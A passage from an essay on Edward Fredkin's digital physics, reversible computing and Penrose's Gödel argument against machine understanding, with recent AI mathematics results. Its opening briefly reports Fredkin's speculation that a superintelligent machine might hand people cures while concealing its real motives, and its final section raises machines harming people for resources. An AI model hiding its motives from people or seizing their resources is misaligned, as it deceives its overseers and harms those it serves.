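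Machines might also keep talking to people for practical reasons. Fredkin told McCorduck that a very intelligent machine could toss people "a few tidbits", such as cures for various diseases, whatever its real motives were. People who received such cures would probably not complain about a lack of communication. The machine would be choosing subjects that interested them, as Fredkin had said it would have to, and they could not tell whether it was interested too.

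## Digital physics and the place of intelligence in it

Fredkin spent far more of his life on physics than on guessing what machines would talk about. Very little of his confidence about artificial intelligence came from his physics, though it may look as if it did. In digital physics the world consists of bits, and every mind is a pattern of them. A thinking machine seems much less strange if everything is already computing.

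### Cells, ticks and moving patterns

The theory assumes that space, time and every other physical quantity each have a smallest unit, an assumption Fredkin called Finite Nature. Space is a three-dimensional grid of cells, each holding a bit or some other small whole number. Time moves in ticks. At every tick all the cells update together, and the same rule determines each cell's new state from the recent states of the cells around it. Nothing else exists at the bottom level, so matter and energy must be patterns in the grid.

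Wright (1988), in *Did the Universe Just Happen?*, explains the idea with a football crowd holding up coloured cards. The picture can slide four seats to the left although nobody changes seats. An electron would move in the same way. A simple example is the glider in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway published in 1970. The glider is a group of five lit cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only turn on or off, but a viewer sees an object moving across the screen.

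Fredkin believed this mainly because he distrusted infinity. Ordinary physics describes the strength of a field by a number whose decimals may go on for ever, so even a tiny region would contain an infinite amount of information. Feynman had the same worry. In lectures in 1964, he complained that a computer would need infinitely many steps to work out what happens in the smallest region of space. Fredkin told Hagar (2016) that he thought Feynman had got this idea from him, but Wolfram doubts it.

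Fredkin also appealed to Einstein's suspicion that the whole numbers in quantum physics call for an algebraic theory and not a continuous one, according to Information Philosopher's *Edward Fredkin*. Quantum mechanics only partly supports this. In Plus' *high fidelity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that measuring which slit a photon went through gives a definite answer. Before the measurement, though, the photon can be in any of a continuous range of combinations of the two possibilities.

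If the world is made of discrete units, they must be too small for any existing instrument to detect. Fredkin told Wright that people could not notice time advancing in steps, even slow ones, because their perception would advance in the same steps.

### The parity rule

The number of possible rules is enormous, even when a cell's next state depends only on itself and its four nearest neighbours on a flat grid. These five cells can be on or off in 32 different arrangements. A rule sets the cell's next state, on or off, for each arrangement, so there are 2³², or about four billion, possible rules.

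The first rule Fredkin found that produced great complexity, according to Wright, was the parity rule. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of the five cells in its neighbourhood, including itself, are on now. Otherwise it is off. Wright dates the discovery to the late 1950s, but the earliest trace Wolfram found is in a student's report of June 1970. Starting from one lit cell, the rule gives:

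| Step | Cells on | Which cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The starting cell |
| 1 | 5 | The starting cell and its four neighbours |
| 2 | 5 | The starting cell and the four cells two places away in a straight line |
| 3 | 17 | The starting cell, the cells two and three places away in a straight line, and the eight cells a chess knight could reach |
| 4 | 5 | The starting cell and the four cells four places away in a straight line |

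The number of lit cells falls back to five because influences cancel in pairs. At each step, a lit cell affects itself and its four neighbours, so over two steps its influence can follow 25 routes. A cell is on only if an odd number of routes lead to it. Two routes lead to each diagonal neighbour (right then up, for example, or up then right) and two to each adjacent cell (move then stay, or stay then move), so these cells are off. Five routes lead back to the starting cell and one leads to each of the four cells two places away in a straight line, so these five cells are on.

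The same thing happens at steps 4, 8, 16 and every later doubling. It also happens with any starting pattern, because the effects of separate lit cells add. If someone draws a letter A in a box eight cells square, the screen is a jumble for seven steps, and at the eighth it shows five perfect As arranged in a cross.

The mathematician John von Neumann had invented cellular automata in the early 1950s to study reproduction, so it is impressive that a rule as simple as the parity rule can copy patterns. However, it copies every pattern equally well, whether a smudge or a letter, so natural selection would have no differences to act on. The parity rule shows how easily a simple rule produces complicated pictures, but life requires much more than complicated pictures.

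A rule for the universe would also have to allow for computers, since the universe contains them. Fredkin therefore wanted a universal rule, meaning one whose patterns can carry out any computation if someone arranges them properly. Von Neumann's universal automaton had needed 29 states per cell. According to Wolfram, Fredkin challenged a student, Roger Banks, to build one with only two, and Banks soon succeeded.

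### Computing without forgetting

Some rules destroy information. Wright mentions one that keeps a cell lit only if all four of its neighbours are lit. Darkness then spreads from a single dark cell until the whole screen is dark, and nobody can tell where it started. Physics at the smallest scale does not seem to destroy information in this way. A film of two atoms colliding, run backwards, shows another collision that the laws of physics allow.

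This was a serious problem for Fredkin, because in the early 1970s most experts thought that computers had to discard information as they worked. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, had shown in 1961 that discarding information is the only part of computing that must give off heat, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. An ordinary AND gate discards information whenever it outputs a 0. It outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of the three other pairs of inputs.

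The Fredkin gate avoids this problem. It swaps two bits if a third, called the control, is 1, and it always leaves the control unchanged. A designer can make it work as an AND gate by fixing one of the two swappable bits at 0.

| Control in | First bit in | Second bit in (fixed) | Control out | First bit out | Second bit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
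| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is 1 only when the control and the first bit were both 1, which is AND. Fixing the swappable bits at 0 and 1 instead makes the second output the opposite of the control, which is NOT. Engineers can build every other logical operation from AND and NOT. Passing the three outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the original inputs.

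The gate also never changes the number of 1s. Fredkin wanted this because physics conserves quantities such as energy and electric charge. In a 2004 article that Hagar quotes, he pointed out that when two 1s go into a NAND gate, which gives the opposite of AND, a single 0 comes out.

However, the gate produces two extra outputs, and throwing them away would still create heat. Charles Bennett of IBM, who had independently proved that reversible computing was possible, solved this by having the machine copy its answer and then run backwards, which turns the extra outputs back into the original inputs.

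Fredkin also imagined a reversible computer made of perfectly hard billiard balls on a frictionless table. A ball in a given place counts as a 1, and its absence as a 0. When two balls collide, they leave along paths that neither would have taken alone. A ball on one of those paths therefore shows that both inputs were 1, so the collision computes AND. Reversing the balls' motion would recover the machine's earlier states.

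Fredkin also found a way to make a cellular automaton reversible. Wolfram traces the idea to a program that drew near-circles on the PDP-1. To find a cell's new state, the method applies the ordinary rule, then flips the result if the cell was lit two steps earlier. Flipping twice changes nothing, so applying the same calculation to the two latest frames in reverse order recovers the frame before them. This works for any rule, including the parity rule.

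Fredkin counted all this as evidence for digital physics, since it showed that computation could be as reversible as nature. It removed a good objection to the theory, but the older, continuous laws of motion are reversible too, so reversibility is no reason to prefer digital physics to them. Wright adds that digital physics does not strictly require reversible computation, because an irreversible computer can simulate reversible billiard balls. Fredkin objected that such an arrangement would be "aesthetically obnoxious".

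### What physicists objected to

When students asked the MIT physicist Philip Morrison about Fredkin's theory, he replied that a computer person naturally thinks the universe is a computer, and that a cheese merchant would think it was a big cheese. Wolfram, who tells the story, had more specific objections and says he raised them with Fredkin countless times.

The hardest problem is quantum mechanics, which on the usual understanding gives only the probabilities of some events, while a cellular automaton is deterministic. Fredkin believed, as Einstein had, that these events seem random only because we don't know their causes. He had some success in showing that a deterministic rule can imitate chance. In 2008 the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft said in a lecture that no deterministic model could make particles decay with a half-life, and Fredkin told him afterwards that he already had one.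 A few years later, Hagar reports, a working version appeared in SALT, a three-dimensional reversible automaton that Fredkin spent years improving.

Besides imitating chance, an automaton would have to reproduce the way measurements on distant particles agree. In 1964 the physicist John Bell considered pairs of particles that separate and are measured far apart. He proved that if nothing travels faster than light and each particle carries its own instructions, the results can agree only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts more agreement than that, and experiments have repeatedly found it. An automaton in which cells respond only to their neighbours should obey Bell's limit. It can exceed the limit only if the grid also fixes what the experimenters choose to measure, so that their choices are correlated with the particles. 't Hooft, who developed his own cellular automaton theory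 after years of conversations with Fredkin, accepts something like this, but most physicists find it incredible.

Feynman raised a related objection. He called Fredkin's programme excellent, but insisted in a 1981 talk that "nature isn't classical, dammit" and that a simulation of it had better be quantum mechanical. He saw that the work of simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the system's size. A quantum computer would exploit this growth, since describing *n* qubits, its basic units, can take 2ⁿ numbers. Fredkin replied that the mathematical space containing those numbers is a technique for getting right answers and not a part of nature. He therefore doubted that a large quantum computer would ever outperform an ordinary one.

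Fredkin's prediction can be tested with a large enough quantum computer. If the cells are as small as the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where many physicists expect the ordinary idea of space to fail, a cubic centimetre contains about 2 × 10⁹⁸ of them, or roughly 2³²⁷. Describing the state of a quantum computer of that size with 330 error-free qubits could take more numbers than the computer has cells. If it worked as predicted, that would be a serious problem for Fredkin's view. Google announced in December 2024 that its Willow chip had completed in minutes a calculation that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. This counts against Fredkin's prediction, but the chip had only 105 qubits, which his grid could handle easily.

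Another objection is that a grid has preferred directions and space does not. Under the parity rule, influence travels *t* cell widths along a row in *t* steps but only about 0.7*t* along a diagonal, so it spreads in a diamond. In 2013 the mathematician Tobias Fritz proved that, for a particle hopping on any regularly repeating grid, the top speeds in different directions form a shape with corners, never a circle or sphere. Physicists also care about smooth symmetries because a theorem by the mathematician Emmy Noether links each one to a conserved quantity.

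In his interviews with Hagar, Fredkin answered that physicists had this backwards, and that if the grid conserves a whole-number quantity exactly, something very close to a smooth symmetry should appear at large scales. This is more plausible than it sounds, because waves much longer than the cells can travel at nearly the same speed in every direction. For visible light on a Planck-sized grid, the difference would be around one part in 10⁵⁷, too small to measure. Relativity is harder to recover, because all steady motion is equivalent in relativity, while a grid defines one state of motion as rest.

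Landauer asked what the computer runs on. If matter consists of information, something has to hold the information, and something has to hold that. Fredkin told Wright that it makes no difference what the computer is made of. It could be electronics or gigantic sewage pipes and manhole covers, and if the rule were the same, the people in it would be the same and could never find out which. He also thought the machine lay outside the universe, where other laws might allow something to come from nothing. That is consistent, but a machine that nobody could ever detect explains very little. Wright thinks physicists would have respected Fredkin more if he had claimed only that the universe behaves as if it were a computer.

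### Where the theory stands

Nobody has found the rule, and no experiment has shown that space consists of cells. Wright judged in 1988 that Fredkin had no single line of reasoning that made the theory very plausible. Fredkin compared his evidence to the footprints, droppings and half-chewed food of an animal he had never seen. Feynman and Minsky admired his mind, but he convinced neither of them that the universe is a computer.

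Some of his ideas gained wider acceptance than the theory. Reversible logic became a standard part of quantum computing, though he rejected that field's large ambitions. Wolfram now says that the universe is computational but is not a cellular automaton. In the theory he has developed since 2020, space is a changing network instead of a fixed grid. This avoids building a grid's directions into space, but most physicists have not accepted Wolfram's theory either.

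### Whether machine intelligence depends on it

In the interviews with Wright, Fredkin described three levels of information processing. At the most basic level it runs physics, at a much higher level it controls life through DNA, and at another level it is thought. He called a mouse "a big, complicated informational process". In *If the Universe Is a Program*, a 2002 magazine column, he was amazed that biologists talk freely about genetic programs while physicists have hardly begun to think that way.

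Fredkin also told Wright that computation "includes intelligence, in my view". Digital physics makes this claim less informative. When Minsky said that thinking is computation, he was attributing to brains something that is not obviously true of stomachs or thunderstorms. If Fredkin is right, stomachs and thunderstorms compute as well, and digital physics does not explain what distinguishes the computations involved in thinking from those involved in digestion.

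Belief in machine intelligence requires only substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of its information processing and not on what carries it out. Many philosophers and computer scientists accept this while thinking that space is continuous. Minsky, the clearest case, helped found artificial intelligence but never accepted digital physics. Fredkin's remark about sewage pipes applies the same thesis to the whole universe. He applied it to people in *On the Soul*, an unpublished manuscript from 2000 that Synytsia discusses at length. There he defined the soul as an informational entity built from the states and arrangements of material things, which does not require space or time to be discrete, and argued that another host could in principle run it.

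Digital physics does add a guarantee:

1. Everything physical follows a rule that a computer can carry out exactly.
2. Brains are physical.
3. So a large enough computer could reproduce everything a brain does.

Anyone who accepts the first step cannot accept Penrose's claim that brains do something no computer could imitate. But a much weaker claim, which Hagar calls the physical Church-Turing thesis, is enough to rule it out. The thesis is that a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone likes. Hagar says most physicists believe it, at least for practical reasons. An approximation should be good enough for a brain, because brains are warm and wet and their signals are noisy. If a thought depended on the fiftieth decimal place of a voltage, the random jostling of molecules would destroy it.

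The guarantee is also useless to an engineer. If each cell were one Planck length wide, a human brain would occupy about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and any computer simulating them all would need at least as many cells. A practical thinking machine has to leave out almost all of this detail, and digital physics doesn't explain what it can safely omit.

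Fredkin wrote in *On the Soul* that a good personal computer of that era could run one person's mind in real time. Such a computer carried out about a billion instructions a second, while a brain has at least a hundred trillion connections between its cells, each carrying perhaps one signal a second. He must have believed that nearly all of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought. Nothing in his physics supports this bold guess about psychology.

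His more famous claims do not follow from digital physics either. A universe made of bits could contain machines that surpass people and ignore them, machines that never do more than play chess, or no machines at all. The dates also suggest that his ideas about artificial intelligence and physics were independent, though their order is uncertain. Fredkin was calling artificial intelligence a next step in evolution in 1963, and the earliest statement of digital physics that Wolfram describes from Fredkin's papers is the 1969 typescript, but Minsky remembered him thinking about the physics as early as 1961.

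In one paper, Fredkin's ideas about machines clearly influenced his physics. *A New Cosmogony*, written for a workshop in October 1992, discusses what might have happened before the Big Bang. In a passage that Synytsia quotes, Fredkin predicts that future machines will be "qualitatively different in intellectual capability than are humans". He then says that whatever made the universe on purpose would differ from both humans and these machines, and might share with them only the ideas of asking questions and finding answers. He used artificial intelligence to help readers imagine an even stranger mind.

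The philosopher Synytsia reads the passage differently, taking Fredkin to mean that artificial intelligence will resemble the intelligence of living things on Earth and remain understandable and predictable. Fredkin's words offer little support for this reading, and it contradicts his 1977 remark that people won't know what computers are doing, or why.

Synytsia's 2026 article mainly argues that progress in artificial intelligence has not confirmed Fredkin's assumptions about a digital world. He also thinks that reducing everything to computation leaves consciousness unexplained, and that Fredkin did not say clearly whether a machine could be conscious. Both criticisms about consciousness are fair. But progress in artificial intelligence could hardly have confirmed the theory. A chip runs the same program whether space is smooth or grainy, so the program's success is not evidence for either.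 Synytsia also hopes that intelligent machines will help settle the question by doing better physics, which is more promising.

### Prediction without shortcuts

Fredkin believed there is no quick way to find out what the universe will do. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without working out the Moon's position on each day in between. With many cellular automata, however, the only way to learn the state at step one million is to go through all the steps before it. Fredkin told Wright that even an all-powerful God would have to do every step with every bit. He added that people could therefore have "pseudo free will", because their behaviour might be entirely determined yet unpredictable.

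There should also be no shortcut to predicting what intelligent machines will do, yet Fredkin predicted that they would not be interested in dominating people or stealing their toys. These claims do not directly contradict each other, because the lack of a shortcut applies to the exact state of every cell, and people can often predict the general result of a process without predicting its details. For example, anyone can predict that the air in a room will still fill it in a minute without knowing where any one molecule will be.

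Even the details of some automata's future states can be calculated without running them. Under the parity rule, one lit cell becomes exactly five after 1,048,576 steps, because that number is a power of two.

Fredkin could justifiably make predictions if he knew of a regularity that would hold whatever the details were. For example, air predictably fills a room because its molecules have vastly more ways to spread out than to gather in a corner. Fredkin had no comparable regularity for the motives of minds that he expected to be qualitatively different from human ones. His physics doesn't rule out predicting those motives, but it is a reason to do so less confidently than he did.

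### A universe with a question

Fredkin also used the lack of a shortcut to explain why the universe exists. If someone wanted the answer to a question and had no quicker method, they would have to run the universe to get it. He presented God as an allegory and told Wright that he had no religious belief, though he declined to call himself an atheist or an agnostic. He still thought it likely that this universe is "a consequence of something I would call intelligent". When Wright asked whether something out there had wanted an answer, Fredkin said yes.

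Fredkin's argument shows why someone with a question might need to run a universe to answer it, but not that anyone had such a question. A river goes through every step needed to determine where its water will go, though nobody set it flowing to learn the answer. One can also accept digital physics without believing that the universe was started to answer a question. Wolfram also explained the world by simple programs, but he told The Chronicle that natural principles control it and that he would not go as far as Fredkin.

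This belief is awkward for the claim that artificial intelligence is one of the three great events in history. If an intelligence set the universe going, non-biological minds existed before the stars, and the third event is less clearly new. The creation of the universe would itself be the work of a mind building a computer. People would have evolved inside that computer, so even human intelligence would be artificial in a sense.

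Fredkin would find it hard to defend his list by saying that it covers only events within this universe, because its first item is the creation of the universe, which on his own account had a cause outside it. He could argue more convincingly that artificial intelligence would be the first intelligence designed by creatures inside the universe, which would be new whatever happened before the Big Bang. That might not matter to whoever asked the question, though. In another passage of *A New Cosmogony* that Synytsia quotes, Fredkin wrote that human existence might or might not be "completely incidental to the purpose", and the same would be true of any machines that people built.

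## Penrose's objection that computers cannot understand

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, rejects the assumption behind all of Fredkin's predictions about machines. He holds that understanding is not a kind of computation, so a computer cannot have it, however fast it runs. He argued this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which he wrote partly in reply to Fredkin.

### The broadcast

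Penrose had planned to write a popular book about physics and mathematics after he retired. In *Roger Penrose*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a radio discussion between Fredkin and Marvin Minsky made him start sooner. He remembered the story of Sam and George in a slightly different form, in which the two computers communicated more than the whole human race in the time their visitors took to cross a big room to reach them. Penrose thought, "I know where you're coming from, but I just don't believe you".

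The story is clearly Fredkin's, so Penrose almost certainly heard him, but Penrose's accounts of the programme differ. The earliest, *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (Penrose 1996), an essay from a 1995 book, names *Horizon* and mentions Minsky "and various people". Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) mentions only a BBC interview with Minsky. In a Polish magazine interview, Penrose and Szymczak's *Kto skonstruuje myślącą istotę, będzie miał wszystkie prawa i obowiązki Boga*, Penrose recalled seeing both Fredkin and Minsky on television in the late 1980s. He said they were very sure of themselves and claimed that within a few years computers would do everything people can do, only much faster.

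Penrose was most likely remembering the *Horizon* edition for which Fredkin described his three great events in March 1982. The BBC clip's file name suggests that the edition was called *Better Mind the Computer*. The date is earlier than the late 1980s, but Penrose also remembered the broadcast coming at about the time Stephen Hawking was writing *A Brief History of Time*, which Hawking began in the early 1980s. Nothing confirms that Minsky appeared in that edition, so the identification is only probable. In 1977 Fredkin had placed his talking computers in the distant future, so the promise of results within a few years may have been Minsky's, or Penrose may have misremembered it.

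### What Gödel proved

Penrose's objection starts from a theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. A system is sound if it proves only true statements.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no sound formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. He gave each formula and each proof a number, which let him turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, G would be false, and a sound system never proves a falsehood. So the system cannot prove G, which means G is true.

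As a student, Penrose had worried that the theorem put some mathematical truths beyond anyone's reach. But a Cambridge lecturer named Steen showed him that anyone who trusts the system's rules has just as good a reason to believe G, even though the rules cannot prove it. Penrose said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this blew his mind, because people get beyond the rules by understanding why they work.

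He gave Penrose and Szymczak's Polish readers a simpler example. A computer told to find two even numbers with an odd sum will try pairs forever, while a person sees that no such pair exists. This example is too easy, because a computer can also prove the general fact in one line, since 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). It searches forever only if its programmer gave it no other instructions.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose's sequel, contains a version of the argument that applies to every program. It uses a numbered list of all the computations that can be run on a whole number, where C₅(8) is the fifth computation run on the number 8. A is a program for recognising computations that never stop. Given two numbers *q* and *n*, A stops only if it has established that C*q*(*n*) runs for ever. The argument assumes that A is sound.

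1. Give A the same number twice. A is now a computation on one number, so it appears somewhere in the list, say at place *k*.
2. Choose *k* as the number. Then A working on *k* and *k* is the very same computation as C*k*(*k*).
3. If A stopped, it would have established that C*k*(*k*) never stops. But they are the same computation, so it would both stop and not stop.
4. So A never stops, and neither does C*k*(*k*).

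Anyone who trusts A and follows these steps knows that C*k*(*k*) runs for ever. A cannot show this, because it would have to stop to do so.

### From the theorem to the brain

Suppose that a program contains every method a mathematician uses to recognise such computations. If she knows the program is sound, she can use the argument to find a truth that the program cannot establish, so it does not contain all her methods. Adding that truth to the program produces a new program with the same weakness. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths using any algorithm (step-by-step procedure) that they could know to be sound.

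Penrose then went much further, arguing that if understanding is not computation and brains are physical, some physical process in the brain must do what no computer can reproduce. Such a process need not be random or supernatural. Penrose describes a toy universe whose future depends on whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Each equation either has such solutions or does not, so the future is fixed, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no single procedure can decide the question for all such equations. Fredkin's universe is computable, so it could not contain a process like this.

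Penrose looks for the process in quantum measurement and expects a better theory to replace its random outcome with a non-computable one. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, because a conventional computer could compute everything it can, only more slowly. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who had read *The Emperor's New Mind*, suggested that the relevant quantum effects occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

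Most scientists think the brain is too warm and wet to sustain the quantum effects Penrose proposes. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such effects in microtubules would break down in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, as Nautilus reports, so a person whose thoughts relied on them would need to have ten trillion thoughts a second. In 2013 researchers in Japan reported detecting vibrations in microtubules, which Penrose and Hameroff took as support, but this is far from showing that a non-computable process occurs there. In a journal summary of his book, Penrose (1990) wrote that his arguments did not critically depend on where in the brain the new physics takes place. Tegmark's calculation therefore doesn't affect the argument from Gödel, but it does leave Penrose without a convincing mechanism.

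### Why speed would make no difference

If Penrose's argument works, the speed that Fredkin relied on is irrelevant, because a faster computer still cannot finish a computation that never stops. Fredkin's machines, Sam and George, could exchange any number of symbols without understanding any of them.

Penrose also argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if consciousness came simply from doing enough computation, the cerebellum should be conscious. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has most of the brain's neurons and controls skilled movements such as a pianist's fingering, but as far as anyone knows it is entirely unconscious. This is a good objection to the view that the amount of computation alone is enough. It does not show that consciousness isn't computation, because the rest of the brain may carry out a different kind of computation.

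Penrose does not rule out all artificial minds. He told Szymczak that some future Frankenstein might build a conscious device that exploited non-computable physics, though he disliked the idea. The title of Penrose and Szymczak's interview means that whoever constructs a thinking being will have all the rights and duties of God. Penrose also wondered why people who expect conscious computers worry so little about what they would owe those machines. So on Penrose's view, Fredkin's third great event could still happen, but not with the machines Fredkin had in mind.

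### Whether mathematicians can know they are right

The weak point in Penrose's argument is its assumption that human mathematical reasoning is sound. Gödel's theorem restricts sound programs, meaning those that never assert a falsehood, but people often assert falsehoods. McDermott (1995) made this objection to *Shadows of the Mind* in *Penrose is Wrong*, arguing that mathematicians make mistakes, so whatever algorithm they embody is not sound, let alone one that they could know to be sound. Alan Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

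Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes. He is concerned with what they can establish beyond reasonable doubt after careful checking, which he calls unassailable. But careful people have been wrong in the kind of judgment his argument requires. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic on axioms that he understood and believed to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

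The philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised a related difficulty in 1960. A person can normally prove only that if the system is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, then G is true, and the system can prove that too. A person does better than the system only by knowing that it is consistent, which is hard to know about a very complicated system. Reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994, Putnam pointed out that a program able to reproduce a mathematician's brain might be far too complex for anyone to understand. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he allowed that a machine might equal human mathematical intuition without anyone being able to prove that it did.

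Penrose considered this possibility and found it unbelievable. He argued that natural selection could hardly have given people a secret algorithm for advanced mathematics when their ancestors had no use for one. He sometimes draws a cartoon in which a mathematician works on a theorem while a sabre-toothed tiger prepares to eat him, and his cousins nearby grow crops and trap a mammoth. In Penrose's view, a general ability to understand helped people survive, and mathematics came later as one of its uses. That is plausible, but a general ability to reason that usually gives the right answer would help people trap mammoths just as well, so the cartoon doesn't show that the ability must be non-computable.

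Penrose also answers the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had suggested that the brain uses "bottom-up" procedures, which improve with experience, rather than fixed recipes for each problem. Penrose says his argument covers these procedures too. Even if nobody can read the program that results, people could know the learning procedure and everything the machine learned from, and these together form a larger algorithm. This is true, but people can know an algorithm without knowing that it is sound. The engineers who train a language model can write down the whole training procedure and still be unable to tell from it which of the model's statements will be true.

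Like Penrose, the logician Solomon Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote in 1995 that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a separate argument in *Shadows of the Mind* that most critics had ignored, and thought it much more interesting. A mathematician supposes that her reasoning is exactly the formal system F. She is confident that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that F′, the system formed by adding the statement "I am F" to F, is sound too. The Gödel statement of F′ must therefore be true. But she has reached that truth using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F, which is all that F′ contains. F′ has therefore proved its own Gödel statement, which is impossible, so she cannot be F.

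This version is ingenious because it requires her only to trust her own soundness, not to check that F is sound. Chalmers replied that this trust is the mistake, because given some modest assumptions, any reasoner who is certain of her own soundness falls into contradiction, whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction is therefore a reason to give up the certainty, not the idea that she is a machine. Penrose answered in 1996 that he needed the assumption of soundness only for a narrow class of mathematical statements, such as that a given computation never stops. But the argument also needs her to reason reliably about "I am F", which is not a statement of that kind. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Koellner tested the argument with precise axioms for truth and knowledge, and found that it failed there too.

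Penrose's argument establishes only a limit on self-knowledge, which is that no one who is a computer program can know both which program they are and that the program is sound. Fredkin could have accepted this limit without changing any of his predictions, because he expected machines to be clever but never claimed they would be infallible.

### What computers have proved

Penrose's objection also has testable consequences. He wrote that a computer could never even properly simulate the outward signs of consciousness, and he held that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. If he is right, computers should do badly at mathematics that takes insight. In *Shadows of the Mind* he described a chess position in which a wall of pawns kept White completely safe. Deep Thought, then one of the strongest chess computers, broke the wall to capture a rook and ended up in a losing position. Penrose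 saw this as a failure to understand, and it was, but one program's blunder doesn't show that all programs must fail in the same way.

Mathematics is a better test, because someone can check the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a proof. Erdős problems are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them easy and some very hard. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

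| Date | System | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Olympiad: 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal | Two mathematicians, using the contest's marking rules |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Olympiad: 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score | The contest's official markers |
| July 2025 | An unreleased OpenAI model | Olympiad: 35 out of 42 | Three former medallists whom OpenAI recruited |
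| October 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | A claim to have solved ten open Erdős problems | Withdrawn: the model had found solutions already in print |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Aristotle (Harmonic) | Erdős problem 728 | Lean |

In 2024, people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on a problem. A year later, both companies' models read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, though a few of the students did.

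An OpenAI executive made the October 2025 claim. The mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. Even a proof that passes Lean needs some human judgment, because Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Newer systems have gone well beyond these results, but the table is enough to test Penrose's expectation.

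None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem. Olympiad problems all have proofs within standard mathematics, so they aren't the kind of truth that the theorem shows a system cannot prove. But the same is true of nearly everything mathematicians prove. If computers can find such proofs, the ability Penrose describes gives people no obvious advantage in ordinary mathematics, which is where he thought it mattered.

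How these systems work also fits the account of Penrose's critics better than his own. A language model proposes arguments, many of them wrong, and another program or a person rejects the bad ones. The model is not a sound formal system and does not need to be one. Given Gödel's proof, it can also explain why someone who trusts a formal system should accept that system's Gödel sentence.

### Good proofs without understanding

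The philosopher John Searle gave a reason to doubt that success at a task shows understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese and get sensible answers back, although he doesn't know the language. Searle concluded that a computer running the same instructions would not understand Chinese either.

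Penrose denied that a computer could simulate everything a brain does, so each mathematical achievement by a machine, such as proving a theorem, makes his position harder to defend. These achievements do not count against Searle, who accepted that such a simulation was possible in principle. Penrose found Searle's story quite persuasive for simple programs but by no means conclusive for immensely complicated ones.

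Penrose could retreat to Searle's position that the machines prove theorems without understanding them. He said in 2020 that neural networks, which learn from huge numbers of examples, have no understanding whatever. He also told Szymczak that it makes no sense to speak of understanding something without being aware of it. If awareness is part of the definition, a correct proof cannot show whether a machine understands, because the proof would be the same whether or not its author was aware of anything. But then Gödel's theorem no longer supports his objection, since it concerns only which statements a system can prove.

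Penrose has also been more open to the idea of machine understanding than this reply suggests. He wrote in 1990 that there would be a fairly strong case for crediting a computer with understanding if it passed a proper Turing test, in which a questioner converses with it and tries to tell it from a person. People judge one another in the same way. He guessed that no computer of the kind that existed then would pass, at least in the foreseeable future. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that questioners who talked with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. Penrose had asked for much more extensive questioning.

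Conversation is also weaker evidence now than it seemed in 1990. Language models learn from human writing, much of it by people describing what they understand and feel, so they would probably talk like conscious beings whether or not they were conscious. New proofs are harder to explain as imitation, but they are evidence of mathematical ability, which may not require awareness.

Many of Penrose's opponents are untroubled by this gap. Aaronson (2016) reported in *Can computers become conscious?* that the default answer to that question in his circles is "obviously yes", because people too are machines that obey the laws of physics. Penrose once tried to convince Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that this view was absurd. He argued that if the right computation is enough for consciousness, certain very large whole numbers must be conscious, presumably because a number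 can encode a whole computation. Hofstadter agreed that they were. A less daring reply is that a number is like a musical score, which produces no music until someone plays it.

Fredkin's prediction that machines would surpass people in intellectual achievement does not depend on whether the machines are aware, because a cure or a theorem is worth the same whoever or whatever finds it. His picture of Sam and George, however, assumes that they are aware. If neither is, they have no thoughts to keep from the person who knocks, and "Things in general" is not a polite simplification of thoughts too deep for people.

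## Whether uninterested machines would leave people unharmed

Machines could harm people whether or not they were aware of anything. Fredkin thought people had little to fear from machines that found them uninteresting, and he would be right if harm came only from malice or rivalry. But a machine with no feelings about people might still need their land and electricity. Some of his remarks about control suggest that he partly recognized this.

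### What Fredkin feared

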